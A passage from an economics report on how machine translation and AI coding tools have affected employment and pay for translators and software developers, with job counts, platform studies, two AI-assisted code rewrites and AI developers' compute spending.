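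Koenig expects superstar effects only where people differ in talent and customers cannot easily replace one excellent performer with several average ones. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), Koenig gave the example of comedy, where two mediocre acts are a poor substitute for a single good one. Bookkeeping and routine customer service may not meet these conditions, so a machine could remove jobs there without making any remaining worker a star.

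Feigenbaum (2024) studied the mechanical exchanges that replaced most local telephone operators one city at a time between 1920 and 1940. Callers had no reason to seek out the best operator, so the change created no stars. It affected the occupation much as sound film affected theater musicians.

Both studies relied on a technology that reached some cities years before others. General-purpose AI models have mostly become available across a country on the same day, so researchers have no blocked cities to use as a placebo. Economists who study AI therefore usually compare occupations that are more and less exposed to it. These comparisons are harder to interpret because the occupations may already have been following different trends.

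## Labor-market studies of translators since machine translation

Machine translation reached the public long before chatbots, so economists can study its effects on workers over a longer period than for most uses of AI. Google launched its Translate website in 2006, released the phone app in 2010 and began switching to neural networks in 2016. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which also translates, followed in late 2022.

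Most texts are translated once for one customer, so the translator's time used to be nearly the whole cost of each job. A machine translation system has a large fixed cost that all its users share, and translating one more text costs almost nothing.

People now translate around a trillion words a month with Google's tools. Human translators would charge $100 billion a month for that at ten cents a word, and it would take about 20 million of them working full-time at 2,500 words a day each, so most of these words cannot have replaced paid work. Studies of translators are meant to measure the much smaller part that did.

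### Google Translate and local jobs

*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared 695 local labor markets in the United States, using searches for Google Translate to measure its use. Translator employment did worse after 2010 in the places that used it more. Coconote's summary of the paper, *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), puts the effect at 0.7 percentage points less employment growth for each 1% increase in use, so a 1% increase would reduce growth from 5% to 4.3%.

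In an essay for the Convoco foundation, Frey, who co-wrote the 2013 Oxford paper on jobs at risk, estimates from this that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. The official count for 2023 was 78,300, so by that estimate the occupation would have been more than a third larger. The 28,000 figure is less certain than the local comparison behind it, because it assumes that places with little Google Translate use show what would have happened everywhere without it.

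A city with many immigrants or exporters probably has more Google Translate searches and more translator jobs, which would hide some of the harm. Frey and Llanos-Paredes addressed such problems with an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use Google Translate but has no other connection to translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, as Koenig did for television. Both methods supported the result.

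Comparing places may still understate the loss of written work. A translator in Ohio can lose a client in New York, and the study would then record the lost job in the wrong place. Interpreters, who translate speech, work locally more often, but the official occupational category combines them with translators.

Demand for language skills in other jobs weakened too. Regions that used machine translation heavily had fewer job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, though Frey reports smaller declines in IT and engineering. The study also examined translators' wages, but its abstract reports no result. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times newsletter, finds that translators' pay relative to the national average peaked around 2010 and then declined.

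### Official counts and a forecast that failed

In 2016 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 68,200 interpreters and translators and projected 80,300 by 2026, according to the trade publication Slator. The table compares later counts with steady growth to 80,300.

| Year | Jobs counted | Steady path to the 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | 68,200 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 76,700 |
| 2024 | 75,300 | 77,900 |
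| 2025 | 73,900 | 79,100 |

As of 2023, the forecast was slightly too pessimistic, and Michigan Public (2024) reasonably reported that the great loss of translator jobs had not happened. By 2025, however, the occupation had lost 4,400 jobs.

Self-employed workers held nearly all the interpreting and translating jobs lost between 2023 and 2025. Their share of jobs fell from 32% in 2023, as Slator reports, to 28% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. These shares imply that the number of self-employed workers fell from about 25,100 to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200.

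The FT finds that employed translators' share of all US employment has fallen almost 20% from its peak. If their number barely moved after 2023, much of that fall probably came earlier, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The number of employed translators has still roughly doubled since *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* counted 25,410 of them, before Google Translate existed.

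Census data instead show a slight rise, from 81,854 people in the occupation in 2018 to 82,682 in 2024, according to Data USA's *Interpreters and translators*. But the census data come from a sample, with a margin of error here of several thousand people, so they could easily miss a loss as large as the one in the Bureau's figures.

The median employed translator earned $60,170 in 2025, above the $50,980 median for all occupations. But the FT reports that translators' typical pay is now below the national average, which high earners pull well above the median. Wagedex, a site that analyzes federal wage data, calculates that translators' median pay rose 16.1% from 2019 to 2025, compared with 24.5% for the typical occupation. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so translators' real pay fell by about 7%. None of these pay figures include the self-employed.

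The Bureau now projects 2% growth by 2035, or 1,500 more jobs. It expects demand for sign language interpreters to rise because of video relay services, which let deaf people make phone calls through an interpreter. Growth in interpreting jobs could hide further losses in written translation.

### Freelance platforms

Online freelance marketplaces record jobs as customers post and fill them, so changes in demand show up there quickly. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?* treats Google's switch to neural translation as a natural experiment. The new system covered only some languages, so the others serve as a comparison group, like the cities without stations in Koenig's television study. On a major platform, translation jobs fell considerably in the languages it covered, and standardized jobs fell more than creative ones.

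ChatGPT arrived in every language at once, so researchers had to compare occupations rather than languages. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (Qiao and colleagues, 2023) matched translators with similar freelancers in construction design, 2,276 workers in all. After ChatGPT's release, the translators accepted 9% fewer translation jobs relative to the designers, and translation made up a smaller share of the work they accepted.

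In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop. Demand for skills that ChatGPT can replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50% below its earlier trend, most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Their comparison assumes the earlier trend would have continued. If online freelancing was already slowing after its pandemic boom, part of the gap is not due to AI.

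Top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations on these platforms did no better than the rest and may have done worse, according to research that *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites. One explanation is that customers who want a cheap, standard text no longer see much reason to pay extra for an expert.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators on these platforms lost income mainly because they had fewer jobs, while their prices changed little. Agencies, which find customers and hire freelancers to do the work, also cut rates.

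### Correcting the machine's draft

Many agencies have stopped paying people to translate from scratch. They run the text through machine translation software and pay a freelancer to correct the draft, a task they call post-editing.

Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the FT that one agency used to pay $5 per minute of video for translation and now pays $1.50 for post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut their per-word rates by about half. A summary that Francis Hult (2026) sent to a linguists' mailing list gives rates of 5 to 15 cents a word for post-editing and 15 to 30 cents for human translation. These second-hand ranges also imply a cut of half or more.

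Whether translators earn less per hour depends on how much time the machine draft saves. Suppose a translator used to earn $100 for a text that took two and a half hours, or $40 an hour. If correcting a machine draft pays half as much, the work has to take no more than an hour and a quarter to keep hourly pay from falling. If it takes two hours, hourly pay falls to $25.

Machine translation saves limited time because the person checking it can't tell in advance which sentences are wrong. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the FT that careful post-editing is two or three times harder than translating. According to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), the nonprofit Open Knowledge Association spent 1,068 hours translating 119 Wikipedia articles with AI, about nine hours each. Its translators changed 27% of the AI's text, and between 5 and 6%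 of the errors altered the meaning. Better drafts need less rewriting, but someone who wants to catch every error still has to read both texts in full.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) found, in an experiment with 300 professional translators, that each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model made translators about 12% faster. Less skilled translators gained the most. Translators' earnings per minute also rose, because the payment for each task did not fall.

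Customers in the market adjust what they pay. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), which draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in various trades, concludes that when workers and clients have the same AI tools, the shorter working time becomes the basis for the price. The experiment measured AI's effect on productivity and provides little evidence about who benefits once customers know how long the work takes.

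Surveys show strain among translators but no mass exit. In a Swedish union survey that Colliander cites, 36% of translators said AI had made it harder to get work and 46% said it was pushing down pay. In a UK survey, only a quarter of translators thought their pay was fair for their experience (Institute of Translation and Interpreting, 2026), yet 66% expected to stay for at least five years (*Translators work related quality of life survey report 2025*). Such surveys miss people who have already left, and professional bodies mostly reach established translators.

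The share of freelancers with less than two years' experience who saw translation as a viable long-term career fell from 69% to 41% in a year, according to ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025*.

### Where customers still pay for people

Courts and government agencies require an expert human translator to sign off on some documents, according to an article by the journalist Timothy Lee excerpted on the blog Chemjobber (2023). This ensures some human work on each of those documents but doesn't set the amount, since a translator can sign a corrected machine draft. The blogger calls the article broadly good news for employees, except for a decade of stagnating wages.

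Customers also pay for human translators where mistakes would be serious. Colliander describes an AI translation of a French legal document that rendered "le demandeur", the plaintiff, as "the requester". A medical translator found that AI had changed "micro" to "milli" in a text, making the dose a thousand times too high. These errors are easy to miss because the surrounding sentences read well.

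Books have a different cost structure because a publisher translates a novel once and sells many copies. If the translator charges $9,600, that adds $4.80 to the cost of each copy when the book sells 2,000 copies and 19 cents when it sells 50,000. Replacing the translator saves almost nothing per copy on a bestseller, so a publisher has little reason to risk a worse book. The incentive to replace the translator is much stronger for academic books and minor genre fiction, which sell few copies. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, said that no legitimate publisher prints raw machine translations (Fan Wenyang 2026, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*). Publishers could still have a cheaper editor revise a machine draft.

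Live interpreting takes labor for every hour of speech, but it has machine substitutes such as AI subtitles. According to *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, interpreting orders in China have fallen by at least 20% because small and medium-sized events now use AI subtitles. The top of the market did well. A full day of interpreting cost 3,500 yuan in 2017, and one company owner can now charge direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for high-end work. These figures come from a handful of interpreters, and the jobs compared may not be identical.

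Many interpreters in the United States work in schools, hospitals and courts. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, elementary and secondary schools employed 9,710 interpreters and translators in 2021 and 10,270 in 2023. Over the same period, the number in the professional-services category that includes translation agencies fell from 20,490 to 18,150. This fits the idea that written translation is more vulnerable than interpreting, although hospitals, which mostly need interpreters, also cut jobs.

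### More translation with less paid work

According to an industry report that Fan cites, Chinese translation companies now deliver nearly 30% of jobs with no human involvement and have people correct a machine draft for about 40%.

Suppose customers used to order 100 texts a month and paid translators $200 for each, or $20,000 in total. Now they take 30 as raw machine output, have 40 corrected at half the old rate, and order 30 translated from scratch. Translators earn $4,000 for correcting and $6,000 for translating, half of what they earned before. If customers then have ten times as many texts translated but take all the extra ones raw, translators still earn $10,000. To restore the old total, customers would have to order 140 corrected texts a month instead of 40.

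Higher demand for raw output cannot help translators, because labor's share of its marginal cost is zero. Higher demand for corrected texts can help, but the price elasticity threshold of 1/s is hard to meet. Suppose an agency charges 25 cents a word, of which the translator gets 15. Halving the translator's rate cuts the price by 30%, to 17.5 cents. Customers then have to order twice as many words to keep translators' total pay unchanged, which requires a price elasticity of nearly 2.

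The FT reports that more companies are dropping post-editing, the human correction of machine translations, because they are satisfied with the machine output. Demand for these unedited texts no longer creates work for translators, however much translation people consume in total.

### Work created through trade

Cheap translation might still create work for people by helping those in different countries do business. Frey compares the cost of language barriers to that of tariffs and suggests that small firms in cities such as Nairobi or Dhaka could use machine translation to bid for projects abroad.

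The best evidence for the trade effect comes from eBay. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) found that exports rose by about 11% after the online marketplace introduced machine translation. But buyers and sellers got the translations without hiring anyone, and the additional work went to the people who made, packed and shipped the goods. The study provides no evidence that translators gained.

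Growing exporters may later need contracts and manuals that a person has checked, which would raise demand for translators. If this effect were large and local, the American cities that used Google Translate most should have gained translators, but Frey and Llanos-Paredes found the opposite. Their comparison would miss any gains for translators in other cities or countries.

The trade argument is also weaker for freelancers who sell language work themselves, because cheaper translation helps them reach foreign clients but also lets those clients do without them. Most of the Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market.

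Other new work is closer to translation. *The landscape for linguists in 2026* (2026), from the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), lists growing roles such as terminology work, cultural advice and managing the risks of AI translation. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes technology-related employment in the language industry as quite healthy. Neither gives figures showing whether these jobs replace the ones lost, and official statistics would count many of the new jobs under other occupations.

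### Who keeps the savings

Training a competitive translation model is expensive, so only a few companies supply the leading systems. Yet these companies capture little of the value of machine translation through direct sales, partly because Google offers its service for free. Colliander cites an estimate that direct sales of machine translation, excluding general AI subscriptions, were about $1.4 billion in 2025. That is about 4% of ITI's $31.7 billion figure for the whole translation market.

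Agencies can rent translation systems, so small ones don't need to pay to train their own. Almost all UK agencies now use AI, but their trade body, the ATC, divides them into innovators and followers by how extensively they use it. Because many agencies compete, customers should get most of the savings from lower translator rates. An agency with a long contract or a trusted name may keep more of the savings.

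Freelancers have little power to resist these cuts. In a survey by the agency GTS Translation, about half of translators said they gave no discount for post-editing. But the FT reports that as experienced translators refuse such work, less skilled people take it on. Newcomers to hand weaving had undercut rates in much the same way.

Some of the money may also have moved to companies that the statistics leave out. China's translation industry shrank in 2025, but Peng told Fan's newspaper that the official figures exclude technology companies that sell AI translation. The American figures that Frey cites show the industry growing by about 10% between 2012 and 2021, from $33.5 billion to $37 billion, but consumer prices rose by about 18%, so its real sales fell.

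### Offshoring, the pandemic and new freelancers

American translator jobs can disappear when agencies send texts to cheaper translators abroad, just as furniture companies moved production to Asia. Machine drafts make this easier by reducing the skill the job needs. The American job counts and the local comparisons by Frey and Llanos-Paredes show a lost job whether the work was offshored or automated, so they cannot distinguish the two.

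The pandemic hurt interpreters' business before AI did. When travel stopped in 2020, annual revenue at the interpreting company in Huxiu's article fell from 700,000 or 800,000 yuan to 300,000 or 400,000. Business had not fully recovered by 2023, when foreign companies were cutting back in China and AI translation was improving. British agencies also faced several problems at once, and the ATC describes the industry as "flying without instruments".

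New freelancers also complicate studies that count jobs per worker. If people who lose other work join a platform, each translator gets fewer jobs even when customers order as many as before. But newcomers cannot explain the fall of almost 50% in new translation projects on major marketplaces in the two years after ChatGPT's release, a figure the FT cites from Oxford Internet Institute data. Some of those customers may have moved to other websites or hired their translators directly.

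The study of Google's neural system is the least vulnerable to these problems. Google introduced the system before the pandemic, and offshoring or new freelancers could explain the result only if they had mainly affected the languages the system covered. But the system was much weaker than the technology agencies use now.

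## Payroll data and productivity studies for software developers

Copying software cost almost nothing long before AI, so developers' work goes into writing a program and then fixing bugs, closing security holes and adding features for as long as people use it.

Software must be maintained over time, however many copies exist. Panchekha describes a software team's output as a steady stream of updates. A program with ten times as many users may need more servers and support staff, but it doesn't need ten times as many developers. According to *Welcome to the age of industrial code*, big technology companies grew so quickly partly because they could sell at industrial scale without the expense of factories. Their biggest cost was workers.

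The closest precedent for AI is the history of software, because AI reduces the labor needed to make the original, whereas looms, carving machines and sound film reduced the labor needed for each additional unit.

### Cheaper code before AI

Programmers have had labor-saving tools since the 1950s. A compiler turns instructions that people can read into the much longer code a processor runs, so a programmer can write one line instead of many. Libraries let programmers reuse other people's code, and open-source projects let them do so for free.

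The comparison between software development and factories goes back to at least 1968, when Doug McIlroy complained at a NATO conference that "the software industry is not industrialized" and asked for catalogs of interchangeable parts, according to *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?*

These tools did not shrink the occupation. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) calculates that real software output per developer rose 150% between 2003 and 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so the number of developers rose. Bessen concludes that a further 50% gain from AI should also add jobs.

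The record supports that forecast less firmly than it seems. Bessen's productivity figure is output divided by the number of developers, so the number of developers has to rise whenever output grows faster than productivity. This doesn't show that cheaper software caused the extra demand, because smartphones, cloud computing and the spread of the internet also gave people reasons to buy more software. Earlier tools also still needed a person to write the program, and AI may not. Bessen accepts that jobs could fall if people stopped wanting new software or if machines could make it without human labor.

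### Two occupations that diverged

American statistics separate computer programmers, who mostly turn a design into code, from software developers, who also design the program. According to *Employed full time*, a data series on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED site, the number of full-time programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007. That 30% drop came long before AI could write code. The number fell again, by more than a quarter, between 2023 and 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that programmer jobs would shrink by 9.6% from 2023 to 2033 while total employment grew by 4%.

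Bessen counts 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A chart that Smith reproduces shows their share of the labor force close to its highest ever in August 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives a lower count of 1,905,400 jobs in 2025, even with testers included, and projects 10% growth by 2035. Bessen's figure is probably higher because it comes from a household survey, in which people describe their own jobs.

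Payroll records disagree with both. ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found fewer developers employed in January 2024 than six years earlier.

Job titles cause some of this confusion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that experienced programmers may become developers, and the same person can do much the same work under either title. Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, avoid this problem in *AI and Coder Employment* by grouping all occupations where programming is an important skill, which cover about 3.7% of American workers. The number of these "coders" grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards.

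That is roughly 200,000 more coders by early 2026, up from nearly six million. If the number of developers grew by 400,000, the other coding occupations must have lost about 200,000 people in total. Up to half of the growth in developers may therefore be people who would previously have worked as programmers or web developers.

Crane and Soto also test whether the slowdown came from the industries where coders work, such as technology companies that stopped growing after the pandemic. They calculate how many coders there would be if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders as it grew or shrank. Actual employment fell behind this benchmark, and annual growth relative to it is about three percentage points lower than before ChatGPT. A slump in the technology industry therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the slowdown could still reflect companies that hired too many coders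 during the pandemic and then let coders' share of their staff drift down.

### Young developers and the Canaries study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026) is the best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment. It uses ADP's monthly payroll records, ranks occupations by how much of their work AI could affect, and divides them into five groups. It then compares employment in these groups for workers of different ages.

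The payroll data show no widespread job loss across the economy. But by June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations more exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Nearly half of the 19% employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations comes from growth in the less exposed ones. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young workers' employment fell about 11% after November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers employed in each set of occupations at the start, there are now 89 in the more exposed set and 110 in the less exposed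 set, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

The 19% covers all exposed occupations, including customer service. For developers, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows large declines in employment at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth in all older groups. The first version of the study found that employment of the youngest developers fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to a newsletter by Yesha Sivan.

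Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year and leave the group, so it shrinks quickly when firms hire fewer graduates, even if they fire nobody. Employment in this age group is therefore a sensitive early measure of hiring, but a poor guide to the size of the whole occupation.

Young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them and in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge. Experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on practice. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, the economist Furman (2026) describes a similar pattern at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He thinks AI could do 95% of the analysis and drafting he did there as a junior staffer, but not the meetings and testimony that filled his time as its chair. The distinction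 between fixed and marginal costs cannot explain this pattern, because junior and senior developers both work on the first copy of the software.

### Objections to the study

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing can also make firms stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately in AI-exposed occupations. The gap between exposed and less exposed occupations has kept widening since rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

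The timing weakens the case that AI caused the declines, though. With the broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the earlier declines were probably due to something other than AI. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they control for education. It is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. They call their results descriptive, not causal.

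Payroll records also miss freelancers and the self-employed, and *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* argues that economists are looking for young workers in the wrong places. The dashboard includes only firms with five years of ADP records. If cheap code leads young developers to found or join new companies, the dashboard would record fewer young developers and none of the new jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern when they let firms enter and leave the sample, which weakens this objection, but founders who pay themselves nothing would still not appear in the data.

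Three and a half years of payroll data can rule out some precedents. Nearly half of American theater musicians lost their jobs in the two years after 1928, and nothing like that has happened to developers as a whole. But the series is too short to distinguish a pause in hiring from the start of a long decline. American cotton mills added workers for generations before they began to cut jobs. Tools that could complete whole programming tasks on their own became common only in 2025, so the data since ChatGPT's release also combine the effects of two technologies.

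### Job postings

American job postings for software developers were still falling when coding agents arrived, but they have since partly recovered. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that software postings rose almost 15% after Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, while postings overall fell 7%. In mid-2026 software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, which implies that they were about 37% below it before the recovery.

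Senior roles made up 71% of the recovery in job openings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%. This fits the Canaries result, although the data come from a different source and measure openings, not employment.

The pattern across occupations also reversed. The occupations most exposed to AI lost the most job postings over 2022 to 2026 as a whole, but gained the most in the last year of that period. A forecast extrapolated from the first three years would have been wrong about the direction of change in the fourth.

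### Trials of coding tools

Experiments on how much AI helps developers have produced conflicting results, partly because the tools keep changing. In a 2023 experiment, programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a small web server 56% faster than those without it. In field trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, AI use raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. But in a trial that the evaluator METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

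METR's original trial used AI tools from early 2025, and its follow-up suggested a speedup. METR judged the new estimate unreliable because many developers would no longer do certain tasks without AI, which biased the comparison. Such trials now generally have this problem, because the tasks people refuse to do without AI are the ones where it helps most.

Bessen cites case studies with productivity gains of 30%, 50% or more. The national gain is much smaller. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, which put it only about 6% above the old trend. One reason may be that writing code is only part of the job. If it takes 30% of a developer's week and AI doubles its speed, the developer gets about 18% more done overall, assuming the saved time goes into equally useful work.

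### Two very large rewrites

The most detailed recent cost figures come from two projects in which AI agents translated an existing program into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Developers had long avoided such rewrites. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026).

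| | Bun, a tool for running JavaScript | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines before, about 780,000 after | More than 800,000 lines after |
| Time taken | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI charges | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Main engineer's time | Most of the 11 days, plus later work | About three weeks |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

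The Bun figures come from Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for mistakes in it. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which contained more than a million checks. The port still introduced 19 known errors, which the team has fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so the list price is the better measure of what another company would have paid.

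In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Stephen Toub describes a rewrite that would have been unaffordable before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 batches of changes. GitHub promoted the rewrite as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) reports that teammates also built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the work, and that no human read all the new code. The $120,000 figure therefore leaves out an unknown amount of labor.

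Labor's share of the first-copy cost fell sharply in both cases. Bun's three engineers would have cost about $402,000 for the year at the median developer's salary of $134,040. The port cost $165,000 in computing and, if it took Sumner a month, another $11,000 at the same salary. Total cost fell by 56% and human work by 97%, from 36 months to one.

In the entry model, where sellers' total spending on first copies stays constant, the saving would pay for 2.3 such projects instead of one, but together they would provide only 2.3 months of work instead of 36. Engineers of this kind earn far more than the median, and at three times the salary the same money would pay for six projects and six months of work. In both cases, the additional projects would replace only a small fraction of the lost labor.

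Rewriting an existing program is an unusually favorable case for AI, because the old program specifies what the new one should do and its tests show whether it does. Engineer's Codex notes that a new product is harder because nobody can check in advance how it should work or feel. Agents build new products too. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes them working for more than six hours on a single task, but engineers first had to organize the project's documentation so that the agents could find what they needed.

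The Bun port did not take work from anyone either. Sumner says the team would never have spent a year on it by hand, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same bugs. The 97% reduction is therefore evidence of how little labor a project may need, but it does not measure job losses.

### The furniture analogy

Developers often compare the arrival of AI-written software to that of factory furniture. Richard Cocks, in *The Flatpack Fallacy*, compares AI-written programs to a flat-pack bookcase. A carpenter may look down on it, but the buyer would otherwise have had "bare floor and books in piles", not a handmade bookcase. Others use the analogy to predict that hand-written software will survive as a luxury, like tailored suits.

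Cocks is right about what people would otherwise have had, and Bun is a good example. The flat-pack analogy also fits the labor that moves to the customer. An accountant who gets an AI to write a tool for her department does unpaid development work, much as the buyer of a flat-pack wardrobe does unpaid assembly, but payroll records will still list her as an accountant.

Furniture manufacturing is a poor precedent for AI in software development because factory automation lowered the cost of making each additional table, while AI lowers the cost of writing each new program. If a machine saves $50 per table, a factory saves $50,000 on a thousand tables and $500 on ten. If AI cuts the cost of writing a program from $500,000 to $100,000, it saves $400,000 regardless of the number of users, which is 40 cents per user for a million users and $40,000 per user for ten.

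AI therefore gives the biggest advantage to software with few users, such as a tool for one office, whereas furniture machines favored standard goods with many buyers and left small shops to build cabinets for awkward kitchens. If careful human work survives anywhere for reasons of cost, it should be in the most widely used programs, where it adds almost nothing to the cost per user and a mistake affects millions. Publishers have the same reason to keep human translators for bestsellers.

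*The rise of industrial software* (Loy 2025) raises a different objection. Loy expects a flood of "disposable software" that nobody intends to maintain, much as cheap printing led to paperback genre fiction. But developers have always built on each other's programs, so cheaper software, unlike cheaper scarves, also makes the next invention cheaper. Loy worries more about who will maintain all the new code, because a neglected program, unlike a neglected table, can let in an attacker.

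### More programs and weaker software companies

Cheaper first copies should have led people to write more programs. Rising real output suggests that they have, but it does not measure the number of new programs. Real output is spending adjusted for price changes, so it also rises when existing programs improve.

Some firms are spending the savings on improving their existing products. Engineer's Codex reports that Shopify is replacing the single codebase behind its mobile apps with two, one for each kind of phone, and that six engineers rebuilt its Shop app in 12 weeks. Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs would predict this in a market where companies compete on quality. Two codebases also need more upkeep than one, although Bun's team now uses AI to find and repair some errors, and people check the repairs.

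The case for custom software inside firms is based mostly on forecasts. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) predicts that most software will soon have "an audience of one company" and that developer employment may pass its earlier peak, though it expects layoffs to exceed new demand for a few quarters.

Crane and Soto offer indirect support. In industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders, such as software and computer services, the number of coders has been flat since late 2022. In all other industries it kept growing by about 2% a year. A shift toward in-house software would produce this pattern, but so would technology companies having hired too many people during the pandemic.

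Packaged software may employ fewer developers than people think. In Crane and Soto's data, about a third of coders work in computer systems design, much of it contract work for particular clients, and only about 1% work for software publishers. The publishers' true share is probably higher, since survey respondents at software companies may describe their employer's industry loosely. Even so, many developers write each program for a single customer, and a cheaper first copy may simply mean less work for them.

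Companies that sell packaged software could lose income before many customers leave. Suppose a firm pays $60,000 a year for a sales-tracking program. Writing its own used to cost $300,000, plus $60,000 a year in upkeep, so the firm could never save money by switching. If AI cuts those costs to $50,000 and $20,000, the firm's own program pays for itself in 15 months. The seller can drop its price to $25,000 to keep the customer, because another copy costs it almost nothing, but it then has much less to spend on developers.

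There are no good figures yet on how often this happens. Bessen mentions a viral essay that rattled financial markets by predicting that AI would replace cognitive work in general, but share prices reflect investors' fears as well as customers' behavior. Large software companies also sell things that cheap code doesn't provide, such as security guarantees and someone to call when the system fails.

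The entry model predicted more originals, and a stable number of jobs as long as people still did most of the work. The number of coders has kept growing slowly, but for reasons outside the model. Total spending on software has risen, which the model assumes doesn't happen, and the two rewrites suggest that people's share of first-copy work can drop much faster than the model allows. The model also doesn't distinguish between young and old workers, so it cannot predict who gets the jobs.

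Part of the recent demand for software engineers comes from AI. Smith notes that many of them now work on improving AI or finding uses for it, and jobs with AI in the title account for over a third of the rise in postings. Investors fund much of that work in the hope of later profits, so some of these jobs depend on continued funding.

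## Measurements of what AI costs to build, run and install

In the Bun rewrite, computing replaced nearly all the engineering labor the job would otherwise have needed. How far it replaces labor in other work depends partly on who pays for AI and whether they pay once or with every use. Developers pay for training, customers pay for inference on each task, and each firm that adopts AI also pays for integration.

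### Training

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to the accounts it published that October when it applied to list its shares. Most of that went to research and development (R&D), a fixed cost that includes training, and an estimated third or less went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

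Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing in the third quarter alone, according to Sacra, an investment research site. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the researcher Josh You puts its spending for all of 2023 at $433 million and finds that OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

The research group Epoch AI has broken down the costs of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures are estimates from press reports, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

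| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| R&D computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference computing | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | Up to 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| R&D computing per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |

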